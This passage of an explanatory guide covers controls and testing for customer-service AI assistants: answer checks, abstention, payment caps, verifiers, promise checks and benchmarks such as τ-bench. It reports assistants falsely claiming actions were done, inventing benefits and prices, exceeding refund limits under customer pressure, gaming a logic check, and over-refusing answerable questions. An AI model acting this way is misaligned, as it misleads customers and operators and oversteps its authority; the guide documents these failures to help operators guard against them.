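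The check's findings can guide a better rewrite. An and colleagues had a model revise answers to questions about six businesses' policies, using the solver's examples of missing conditions. After three rounds, the logic check approved 46% of the answers, up from 9%.

Repeated rewriting is risky, though, because the model may learn from the feedback how to pass the check without making the answer true. In another of the paper's tests, the source documents didn't contain answers to 14 of the questions, so no rewrite should have passed. After up to ten rounds, the logic check had approved one of the 14, and the panel of three verdicts had approved nine. Three other, more lenient judges had approved all 14. One rewrite followed by a handoff is probably a sensible limit.

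### When the source itself is wrong

Checking answers against their source documents might have caught the Hamm clinic's false answers, which apparently contradicted accurate documents. But this check misses any error that the assistant copies from its source.

Suppose that 60 of the 200 false answers in the illustration come from an outdated page. The check passes all 60. It catches 126 of the other 140 (90%) and misses 14. That leaves 74 false answers instead of 20. Correcting the page would remove 60 of them, while a better check could remove at most 14.

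Telling the model to be careful doesn't solve this either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) instructed three small models to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the study removed the correct answer from the passages, the models answered at most 3% of questions. When it replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as another person's name, they answered 41.6%, and most of those responses repeated the wrong answer. The models had followed the instruction, since the passages did contain enough information to answer.

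Setiawan also compared each answer with what the model would have said from memory, and had the model decline to answer if the two conflicted. This cut the replies to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. It would help little with an airline's refund rules, which the model may never have learned, so the operator needs a person who knows the rule to read the page.

### Letting the assistant say it doesn't know

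An operator can train an assistant to decline to answer, or have it decline whenever some measure of confidence falls below a set threshold. The drawback of both methods is that more questions go unanswered.

In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), a system gains accuracy by declining more questions. It scores how far it can trust the evidence for each question and declines those with the lowest scores. On a test designed to attract misleading evidence, its accuracy was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it declined the bottom 20% and 78.0% when it declined half. For 1,000 questions, those rates give the following results:

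| Questions answered | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 526 | 474 |
| 800 | 496 | 304 |
| 500 | 390 | 110 |

The first 200 refusals blocked 170 wrong answers and 30 right ones. The next 300 blocked 194 wrong answers and 106 right ones. If the customers who got no answer phoned staff, those 300 refusals would be worthwhile at the costs in the airline example for questions about bereavement refunds, but not for questions about baggage allowances.

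Parchiev and colleagues tested two checks on an assistant that answers from its memory of long conversations. One check, before the assistant drafts an answer, decides whether there is enough evidence to answer the question, and the other follows the draft. Accuracy among the answers the assistant gave rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but it withheld 35.9% of its answers, about a third of which would have been right.

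Training can make a model far more willing to abstain, but not necessarily better at choosing when. Thakur and colleagues compared a small model with a version trained to abstain. The trained version admitted that it lacked the answer in 89.3% of the unanswerable cases, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the questions whose answers were in the encyclopedia. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found models declining questions when the supplied text contained the answer. Waiting for better models may not help much, since neither size nor release date was significantly related to admitting ignorance across the 27 models Thakur and colleagues tested, although larger models answered more accurately.

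Declining one part of a question does less harm than declining all of it. If the woman with the non-refundable ticket asks about her illness and the search finds only the voucher rule, the assistant can state that rule, say that it found no rule on refunds for illness, and pass that part to someone who can look it up before her flight.

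## Limiting what the assistant can offer and do

An assistant that receives the current refund policy with every question can still approve a refund the policy rules out, or promise one that nobody has approved. The most reliable way to prevent this is to let the model make fewer decisions.

### Amounts that come from software

If the woman with the non-refundable ticket asks for her money back, the model identifies her request and collects any missing facts. As in a lookup, ordinary software supplies the answer and the model may only relay it, but here the software also applies the airline's rules to her booking. The result might be a C$400 voucher if she cancels before departure. If she accepts, the voucher software recalculates the amount from the booking, so a wrong figure from the model can't change what the airline pays.

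Goodwill payments need the same treatment, because models differ widely in how generous they are. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated complaints in five industries. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on average, yet DeepSeek handled the complaints better. The models often offered compensation before finding out what had gone wrong. All four models that were given guidance on procedure handled complaints better, but GPT-5's average offer fell by only 2% and Llama 3.3's nearly doubled. If an operator leaves the amount to the model, what it spends on compensation will depend on which model it uses.

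A person should have to approve any payment above a set amount. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit with six models. A user demanded an immediate refund of $1,200 from a support agent that could approve at most $500, so the right response was to pay nothing and pass the request to a person. When nothing outside the model enforced the limit, the agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When software rejected any refund above $500, no refund above that amount went through, but in nine trials the agent paid $500 even though the customer had never agreed to accept the smaller amount.

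Agents with detailed specialist instructions and no cap handled 57 of the 60 trials correctly, compared with 48 for the capped agents. Instructions clearly matter, but only the cap rules out a payment of $1,200. The researchers work for Skilder, which sells this kind of control, and they tested a simulation of it. Their cap applied to each payment separately, so an operator also needs a limit on the total for each claim. Without one, an agent could pay out $1,500 in three payments of $500.

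The payment software should also check the facts behind a payment. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, each in two agent programs, on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. When the models only had to judge whether a described action was justified, they were right in 78% to 98% of cases. When they had to look up the facts and take a single action, they succeeded in 31% to 61%. A refund of the right amount still counted as a failure if the agent hadn't first established that the charge was a duplicate. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted too soon, but once they had the evidence they usually acted correctly. If the refund tool looks for the second charge itself, the agent has one fewer chance to skip the check.

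### Retrieving the policy and not following it

Stettler and colleagues also tested whether agents follow a policy they have just retrieved. In their example, a business customer complains about an outage. The agent must open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines the extension, the agent must offer a 50% service credit. It may refund up to $500 only if the customer declines the credit too.

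The researchers ran each of the six models five times in each of three set-ups. In one test, the customer turned down the extension and asked for a refund. The agents retrieved the current policy in all 30 trials in every set-up. But they took the required service-credit step in 20 trials when they had a single list of tools, 20 with Skilder's system, which releases tools according to the agent's role, and 14 when they worked in teams of specialist agents.

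In a further test, the software blocked any refund until it had a record of the ticket, the extension offer and the credit offer. With this rule, no agents refunded too early. Without it, agents with the single list did so in nine of 30 trials, and agents with Skilder's system in five.

The effect on the whole task was less consistent. The number of fully successful trials rose from 20 to 27 with the single list but went from 25 to 24 with Skilder's system, a difference too small to mean much. Some agents never recovered after the software blocked them. The generic rule worked as well as the vendor's version, so an operator can write such a rule for its refund tool without buying a new platform.

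### PolicyGuard

A rule in code can check an amount or a sequence of records, but it can't easily determine whether a customer agreed to a booking after seeing a full summary. PolicyGuard, a system Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a second language model, called a verifier, to check this.

Whenever the assistant tries to change a record, for example by cancelling a booking, the software holds the request and sends the verifier the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that type of change. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the request. If it blocks the request, it also returns a short message listing what is missing, such as an offer of insurance, so the assistant can fix the problem and try again. Requests that only look up information skip this check.

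The researchers tested PolicyGuard on 50 simulated airline tasks and measured Pass^4, the share of tasks an assistant completes correctly in all four attempts. With PolicyGuard, that share rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the gain came from better refusals. In 24 of the tasks, the customer wanted something the policy forbids, and with PolicyGuard all three models handled every one correctly in all four attempts. The other 26 tasks required the assistant to make a permitted change. GPT-5.4 reliably completed only five of those, the same number as without PolicyGuard.

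The verifier needs to read the conversation. When the researchers removed the dialogue from a version that used only the written policy, it let through no changes in 104 attempts at tasks that required one. ToolGuard, a rival fixed-code system that doesn't read the dialogue, lowered Sonnet's score from 72% to 58% by blocking legitimate changes. A separate check also helps. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own requests with the same policy and checklist, its score rose only to 50%.

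The verifier still makes mistakes. In one case it accepted the assistant's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, but the booking software rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. Ordinary checks like this one are therefore worth keeping as a backup to the verifier.

### PolicyGuide

PolicyGuard can do little when most of the work happens before any record changes. If a customer's phone has no signal, a telecom assistant has to find the cause, explain which setting to change and check whether the change worked. The assistant can skip a step without making a request that PolicyGuard would receive.

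The same team's *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, August 2026) follows the procedure from the start. A language model first turns each policy into a workflow graph, a kind of flow chart in which every step has a condition for completing it. Before the assistant answers each customer message, a verifier starts from the last recorded position on the chart and moves forward until it reaches a step whose condition is not yet met. It then gives the assistant that step to carry out next. Ordinary code stores the position, so the assistant doesn't have to keep track of it.

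The table shows Pass^4 for GPT-5.4 with each system.

| Tasks | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Most of PolicyGuide's gain came from telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements depend on doing things in the right order, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. The retail gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

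Giving the assistant the flow chart without the verifier worked much less well. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.33 with the chart in its instructions and 0.68 with PolicyGuide. On 40 retail tasks, adding the chart reduced its score from 0.58 to 0.35.

But PolicyGuide mostly gives advice. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the assistant immediately tries again, the change can go through. It also lets the conversation continue if the verifier breaks down. On the 24 airline tasks that called for a refusal, it was slightly less reliable than PolicyGuard, getting 22 right in all four attempts. An operator that wants a firm limit on refunds should still put it in the payment software.

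### Promises made only in words

A payment cap and PolicyGuard both act when the assistant tries to change a record, so neither can stop it from just writing "your refund is approved". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard does not separately check a promised refund if the assistant never tries to issue it. PolicyGuide gives advice before the assistant replies and doesn't inspect the finished reply. BMW Toronto's chatbot made its offer in a text message, so a check on record changes alone would probably have missed it.

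The ordering rule has a related weakness. Stettler and colleagues found that models sometimes described the extension to the customer without using the tool that records the offer. If the customer declined, the rule would then treat the offer as if it had never been made.

Assistants also report actions that never happened. An agent described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) told its user that a booking was complete without confirming it, and added both flights to the user's calendar.

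*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder or a call from staff. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do, the four small open models made a promise they could not keep, or falsely reported an action as done, in 46% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4%, although it also graded its own replies. When a scheduling tool was available, the small models still failed to use it for about 8% of the promises that depended on it.

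### Matching the reply to a record

The operator has to check the reply as well as the tool calls to catch such promises. The software holds each finished reply and looks for commitment language, such as an approval, an offer, a promised callback or a claim that something is done. A language model should do this search, because a list of phrases would catch "approved" and "guaranteed" but miss "you're all set". Ordinary code then looks for a record that supports each sentence the model flags.

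The record has to match in detail. Tang and colleagues' checker tests only whether the assistant called the right kind of tool, so a promise of C$500 would pass even if the assistant had requested C$50. An operator should also compare the customer, the booking, the amount and the status. A refund assistant might follow rules like these:

| Refund record | What the assistant may send |
|---|---|
| None | "I can't confirm a refund. You can apply on this page." |
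| Request received | "We have your request, but nobody has approved it yet." |
| Approved for C$380 | "Your refund of C$380 is approved." |
| Payment sent | "We sent C$380 to your card on 4 June." |

Having the software write these sentences from the record is safer still. The check on the reply then serves mainly to keep the model from adding promises of its own.

If no record matches, the assistant should get one chance to make the missing tool call. If that fails, it can rewrite the reply without the promise. Tang and colleagues compared rewriting with two fixes that use fewer resources on the small models. The figures are changes in percentage points.

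| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Wrong refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can and can't do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check the reply and rewrite it if necessary | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only makes the reply honest. The customer who asked for a reminder learns that she won't get one, even though the assistant had a tool to set it.

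The checker found 92% of the failures that human reviewers identified, and 69% of its flags were correct. Its typical mistake was to treat an honest "I can't do that" or a clarifying question as a promise. Half the replies in the sample were chosen because the checker had found a promise or a false claim in them, so a larger share of its flags would be false in everyday use. False flags matter less if the software rewrites flagged replies instead of withholding them.

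### Provisional prices

An assistant sometimes has to mention a price before anyone has approved it. It should then say that the price is provisional, who has to approve it and what could change it. A car dealer's assistant could write, "Our estimate is C$20,000. This isn't an offer, because a manager has to inspect the car and approve the price first."

The checker also has to block later messages that contradict this wording. The operator shouldn't label every quote provisional, because customers need to know when a price is firm and will soon ignore a warning they always see.

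### Customers who press or mislead the assistant

Some customers push for an exception, and some make false claims, often by mistake. A customer's message is good evidence of what she wants and whether she agrees to a change, but weak evidence that a manager has approved a refund or that her ticket is refundable. PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both tell their verifiers to accept such claims only when a lookup confirms them.

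This helps, but it doesn't stop every attempt. In tests where simulated customers gave false reasons to get forbidden airline changes, 20% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.4 alone, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

A user's claim may make the assistant more careful if the assistant can check it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 31 agents with users who claimed, sometimes falsely, that nothing else depended on a record they wanted the agent to act on. When users said this, nearly every agent got better at acting only if it was true. Agents also became about three times as likely to open the records that would disprove a false claim.

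Removing the assistant's access to a tool gives stronger protection. Stettler and colleagues ran trials in which a user pressed for an action that a support agent should never take. Agents with access to every tool carried out a forbidden action in 23 of 60 trials, while none did when the tool was unavailable.

If a customer says that someone has promised her a refund and the assistant can't find a record of it, the assistant should pass the claim to a person rather than reject it. The customer may still be right. Moffatt was telling the truth about what Air Canada's chatbot had said.

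### Cost, delay and wrong refusals

PolicyGuard added roughly one or two US cents and 13 to 45 seconds to an airline conversation, depending on the model. PolicyGuide added 34 to 56 cents and made conversations more than five times as long. The average retail conversation went from 35 seconds to 194, including the simulated customer's side. Some real customers would give up before the end.

The value depends on the task. In telecom, PolicyGuide raised GPT-5.4's single-attempt success rate from 38% to 87%, at a little over a dollar per extra success. In retail, the rate rose only from 80.0% to 80.9%, so each extra success cost nearly $40, if the gain is real. PolicyGuard's extra successes on airline tasks cost about 16 cents each. These figures are rough because the researchers measured some of the costs on a smaller set of tasks, but they suggest using PolicyGuide only for long procedures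 in which the order of steps matters.

Switching to a smaller verifier model, GPT-5.4 mini, cut PolicyGuard's typical check from 7.9 seconds to 2.6, but the airline score dropped from 58% to 52%.

Verifiers also block valid requests. In one of the PolicyGuard tests, a customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The verifier blocked the change because the reply was not the single word "yes". Gemini completed this task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but only once with it. In another task, the customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier required the assistant to make a second, formal offer.

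Some of these errors come from the checklist, which a language model writes from the policy. When the researchers compared the two, the checklist captured 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. It also listed three free bags for some passengers instead of four. The person responsible for each rule should therefore read the checklist before launch. If the verifier blocks the same request twice, the software should pass the request to an employee who can see the reason for the block and overrule it.

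## Testing the assistant on questions inside its domain

Every control described so far lets some errors through. To find out how many remain, an operator has to ask the assistant the questions its customers will ask and compare its replies with known correct answers. Tests of a topic filter don't measure these errors, because they only measure which questions the filter allows.

### Writing the questions

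Testing naturally starts with the operator's list of foreseeable questions. For each one, the person who owns the rule should write down the correct answer before seeing the assistant's reply, because a fluent wrong answer is persuasive.

Most test questions should be neutral. The three that the Hamm clinic's chatbot got wrong took no cunning to write, and anyone at the company could have tried them before launch. Each rule also needs several questions, since an assistant can state the main rule correctly and still fail on its exceptions. For the airline in the earlier example, a small set might look like this:

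| Case | Test question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "I'm ill and can't fly on Friday. Can I get my money back?" | No refund, but a voucher if she cancels before departure |
| Exception | "You cancelled my flight. Do I only get a voucher?" | No, a full refund |
| Missing fact | "Can I get a refund?" | A question about the ticket and the reason |
| Missing rule | "Can my sister use my voucher?" | That it found no rule on this, and an offer to ask an employee |

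Operators have to write their own test questions about cases that no rule covers, because public benchmarks often guarantee that the answer exists. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can build a support agent for a business, puts every fact about the policy in a document or gives it to a simulated client. The researchers acknowledge that real requirements can be undocumented or contradictory, and that they don't measure whether the model notices such problems.

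Testers should ask every question in several wordings, including a short one with typos and one that shows the user hopes for a particular answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models and found that even much more accurate ones remained sensitive to rewording, as New York's chatbot was.

The tests need checking too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, checks whether each case's request is natural, consistent and solvable without information only the examiner has. An operator can try its own test cases on an experienced employee who has the policy but not the answers. If she reaches a different answer, either the test or the policy needs correcting.

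For assistants that can change records, each case should also specify what must happen and what must not. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checks up to six things: the expected actions, their details, their order, the content of the reply, the final state of the records, and anything forbidden. For the passenger who is ill, the reply must mention the voucher and its deadline and must not promise a refund, and no payment should appear in the records.

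One run of each test isn't enough. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that sells access to many firms' models, describes GPT-4o mini cancelling a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel and promising a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, the model refused. If an assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have about a 65% chance.

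### τ-bench and Pass^k

The best-known tests of customer-service agents are τ-bench (tau-bench) and its successors. The AI company Sierra launched the original in June 2024 with two settings, a shop and an airline. The assistant receives a written policy and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer, following a script the assistant can't see. According to *CAST* (2026), the shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and seven of its 15 tools can change records.

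When the conversation ends, software carries out the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the assistant left. In the version OpenRouter runs, the software also searches the assistant's messages for required text, such as a total price. The assistant gets one point if both checks succeed and zero otherwise.

Sierra added telephone support in 2025 and released a third version in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes this version, which includes voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents.

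τ-bench also introduced Pass^k, which counts a task only if all k attempts succeed, as Pass^4 did in the PolicyGuard tests. If an assistant succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. Pass^k is the average over all tasks. An assistant that succeeds in seven of eight attempts gets 35/70, or 0.5, for Pass^4.

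An assistant that succeeds in 95% of attempts would succeed four times in a row only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81) if the attempts were independent, but real attempts at the same task are not. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of attempts at airline tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 13% of them in all four attempts, but it completed 44% because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

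Customers usually ask a question once, so the ordinary success rate is the better guide to how many get a bad answer. Repeated runs help the operator find the questions that cause trouble. If the assistant always gets a question wrong, the source page may be bad. If it gets the question wrong only occasionally, the question is more likely to need a prewritten answer or a stricter check.

### Full marks for a broken promise

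An assistant can leave the database correct and still tell the customer something false. Cao and colleagues, who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, tested for this in March 2026 by running GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task. They had GPT-5 judge the full conversations on several measures, four of which compare the assistant's words or actions with a record.

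| Measure | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the rules with the written policy | Kimi described a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist |
| Policy compliance | Actions with the written policy | Mistral changed a flight's destination, which the policy forbids |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions with the actions taken | A customer agreed to a transfer, and the assistant never made it |
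| Data faithfulness | Facts and figures with the results of lookups | Kimi said that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. |

All three models scored 1.00 on tone, on matching the customer to the right account and on protecting personal data. But between 27% and 78% of the successes τ-bench recorded contained a violation. The next table counts a success only if the conversation also passed all four measures, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered her questions.

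| Model and setting | Success rate | Without a violation | Pass^4 | Without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A shop that chose between Kimi and Mistral on the usual score would have picked Mistral, which was much worse once violations counted.

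The models also failed in different ways. In the airline conversations that were scored as successes but contained violations, 78% of Kimi's errors were false statements about the policy or breaches of it. Mistral more often invented facts and figures. For example, it told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his agreement and charged him $209. The conversation got full marks because the final state of the database matched the benchmark's target. An operator can use such results to decide which controls to buy, since an answer check targets false statements and a verifier such as PolicyGuard targets forbidden actions.

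Another task shows how little the database check covers. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel or change. Mistral correctly explained that she couldn't have a refund, then offered to cancel anyway and give her a $100 travel certificate because she was a Silver member. The policy contains no such benefit. Mistral also offered her a flight two days later, with a made-up flight number and price. She accepted the cancellation and the certificate, and the conversation ended. Nothing in the database had changed, so Mistral got full marks.

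GPT-5 got full marks on the same task for a far better conversation. It refused the forbidden changes and found her a new flight for $186, as the policy allows, although it also tried to transfer her after she had said she didn't want that. The simulated customer agreed to the booking, but her message also contained the signal that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 never had a chance to book the flight. Booking it would have changed the database, and GPT-5 would have scored zero.

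Mistral's conversation ended the same way. The model was clearly responsible for the invented certificate, but the simulator may have caused the missing cancellation. The simulator caused at least two of GPT-5's failures to carry out a promise, so the study probably overstates how often the models cause such failures.

### How far to trust the judge and the benchmark

Reviewers read all 131 airline successes in which the judge had found a violation. They confirmed 93.8% of the cases for GPT-5, 94.4% for Kimi and 95.2% for Mistral. These figures measure the judge's precision, so they don't show how many violations it missed in the conversations it passed. GPT-5, which had the best results, was also judging its own conversations.

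The reviewers were not entirely consistent. In the family-emergency task, they counted GPT-5's statement that the customer couldn't add insurance after booking as correct, but listed the same statement from Mistral as an invented rule. The study also treats all violations equally, so a needless transfer disqualifies a conversation just as a false price does. The range of 27% to 78% therefore doesn't estimate how many customers would lose money.

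The benchmark has larger faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a university leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. The leaderboard's top agents score below 60% on the full set and above 80% on the other 26 tasks. Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks. An operator should expect similar mistakes in the first draft of its own test and have someone read every failed case before blaming the assistant.

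### Scores from later in 2026

Newer models do better on the standard score. In OpenRouter's latest run, on 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks with 80.0%, and the top 49 entries all scored at least 74%. Most of their scores varied by one to three points between runs, so the list doesn't help much in choosing among them. OpenRouter also points out that many tasks call for a refusal, and an assistant that does nothing passes those.

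The banking tasks are much harder. Sierra reports that GPT-5.2, the best model when the tasks launched, completed about 25% of them. It completed only 40% even when it was given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right page was again only part of the difficulty.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, tested GPT-5.4 in all four settings. They also searched for customer behaviors that would make the assistant fail more often while keeping each task solvable.

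| GPT-5.4 | Success, usual customers | All three attempts | Success, harder customers | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.7% | 78.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Telecom | 81.5% | 70.4% | 56.2% | 35.2% |
| Retail | 78.4% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 55.6% |
| Banking | 33.3% | 19.3% | 27.5% | 15.8% |

Simulated customers tend to be unusually cooperative, so operators should include some who give vague answers or change their minds. Operators also need to check that the simulator follows its script. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from another benchmark with varied customers and found that in 28% of them, the simulated customer had made a mistake serious enough to affect the task.

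Published scores for the same model can differ widely. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a compilation of reported results, lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on telecom tasks. Xie and colleagues measured 81.5%, and Kang and colleagues got 38% without their verifier. The benchmark version, the simulated customer and the model's settings can affect the result. A supplier's score is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform with another company's policy and tools.

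An operator whose assistant answers phone calls also has to test it with audio. Sierra found that voice assistants completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. A single misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the assistant from identifying the caller.

### Tests built from procedures

A company can turn its own procedures into tests. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a method in *Beyond IVR* with JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 conversations. A language model invented procedures for online shopping, loan applications and telecoms and laid them out as charts, which contact-centre staff checked. The researchers then listed every route through each chart and created a normal test for each one. They also made harder versions in which the customer left out a necessary detail or a tool failed.

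A conversation scores zero if the assistant misses, adds or misplaces a tool call. Otherwise, the score is the share of details the assistant passed to the tools correctly. With the whole procedure in one prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.87 on normal conversations, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when a detail was missing. When software gave it one step at a time, much as PolicyGuide does, it scored 0.87, 0.86 and 0.53.

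GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones should do better. But the two designs would have scored the same on a test with only complete requests and working tools. In one conversation, a customer gave a credit score of 720, and the assistant submitted 700, an example figure from the tool's description. An operator could easily overlook this mistake.

JourneyBench scores tool calls, so an invented rule in an otherwise correct conversation would not lower the score. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic checks with language-model judges. The researchers, at the communications company Dialpad, extracted common procedures from about 350,000 real support transcripts. Experts approved 80 of the procedures, and the team used them to create 500 test scenarios.

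GPT-5.4, the best of the 17 models, passed the automatic checks in 90.6% of conversations. The checks tested whether it had used the required tools, recovered from any attempt to use an unavailable one, and ended the conversation. Five language models then judged whether it had followed the procedure, reached an appropriate outcome and avoided claiming actions it hadn't taken. On average, they passed 45.0% of its conversations. Ministral 8B, a small model, passed the automatic checks in 86.8% of conversations, but the judges passed an average of 10.8%.

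The strictest judge passed 33.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations, and the most lenient passed 58.6%. Across all the models, pairs of judges reached the same verdict 84.2% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because most conversations failed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.524.

The 45% is not a reliable estimate for a deployed assistant, because no human reviewers settled which judge was right and the researchers limited the models' reasoning. The ranking is more reliable, since all five judges put GPT-5.4 first. An operator can use a language-model judge to compare two versions of its assistant. Before relying on the judge's error rate, though, it should have people grade a few hundred of the same answers, including some that the judge passed, since those contain the errors it missed.

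### What 300 correct answers prove

An assistant that answers 300 test questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate near 1%, which would mean about 500 wrong answers in 50,000 conversations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score on the test would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

As a rule of thumb, if the assistant makes no errors on n questions, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. Any errors raise this limit quickly.

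| Wrong answers in 300 | Measured error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

These limits apply only if the questions are a random sample of what customers ask. Asking 75 questions four times each gives less assurance than asking 300 different ones, because the assistant tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. The operator needs a random sample of real messages to estimate the error rate, and a separate set of difficult questions to find faults.

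Testers should also withhold some questions from the developers. Once developers have corrected the assistant's answers to a set of test questions, a perfect score on that set is little evidence that it will answer new questions well.

### Deciding what to release

A high overall score can hide a serious problem with one topic. Suppose an airline's test contains 950 questions about baggage and 50 about refunds. If the assistant gets five baggage questions and ten refund questions wrong, it is right 98.5% of the time overall but wrong on one refund question in five.

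Public benchmarks show the same effect. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 has an average Pass^3 of 0.58, based on 0.80 on ordinary tasks, 0.48 on tasks designed to provoke hallucination and 0.46 on ambiguous requests. GPT-5 averages 0.54 but scores 0.60 on the hallucination tasks, so an operator worried mainly about invented answers might reasonably prefer it.

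The release criterion should therefore be a maximum error rate for each type of question, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The operator should set these limits before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to loosen them to meet a launch date. For bereavement refunds, the break-even rate calculated earlier is about 0.9%. The table adds an illustrative limit for baggage and one for the pharmacy's assistant.

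| Type of question | Maximum error rate | Correct answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage allowances | 5% | 59 |
| Bereavement refunds | 0.9% | about 325 |
| Combining medicines | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The airline gets 400 bereavement questions a month, so last month's messages would be enough for the second test. A reviewer who took two minutes per answer could grade 325 of them in about 11 hours. If she found one error, the airline would need to grade about 510 answers in total, with no other errors, to meet the same standard. A test of 30,000 answers is impractical, so the pharmacist keeps answering the pharmacy's questions.

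Some failures should stop a release even if they are rare. If the assistant tells a single test customer that it has approved a refund when no record of the refund exists, the check on its promises has failed, and the operator should fix that check before letting the assistant discuss refunds.

If the assistant fails to meet the limit for one type of question, the airline needn't delay launching it for the others. It could start with baggage questions in June, show a fixed text about bereavement refunds, and retest the assistant's own answers about those refunds once it has an improved version.

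## Finding and repairing wrong answers after launch

An airline that launches its assistant with a measured error rate of 1% on baggage questions knows that some customers will get wrong answers, but not which ones. Customers seldom report the errors. The woman who fell ill before her flight believed the reply about refunds and may well have thanked the assistant for it. No filter blocked the reply, and the airline's software probably recorded the conversation as a success.

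Suppliers often measure success this way. Intercom sells a support assistant called Fin, and its glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes "hard" resolutions, in which the customer usually confirms that the problem is solved, from "soft" ones, in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread the customer bosbeest started on the company's forum, Intercom explains that it bills a conversation as resolved when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. Under that definition, the airline would have paid its supplier for the false refund reply.

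Confirmation is only slightly better evidence. A customer points out in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) that people may confirm an answer and discover later that it was wrong. The customer asks Intercom to report how many people start a new conversation within a set period. That would help, but the period would have to be long. New York City's proposed rules would count customers who return within 72 hours, whereas the woman with the ticket would have returned after a month. She might also have returned by phone, a problem raised in another forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

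### Cursor's one-device rule

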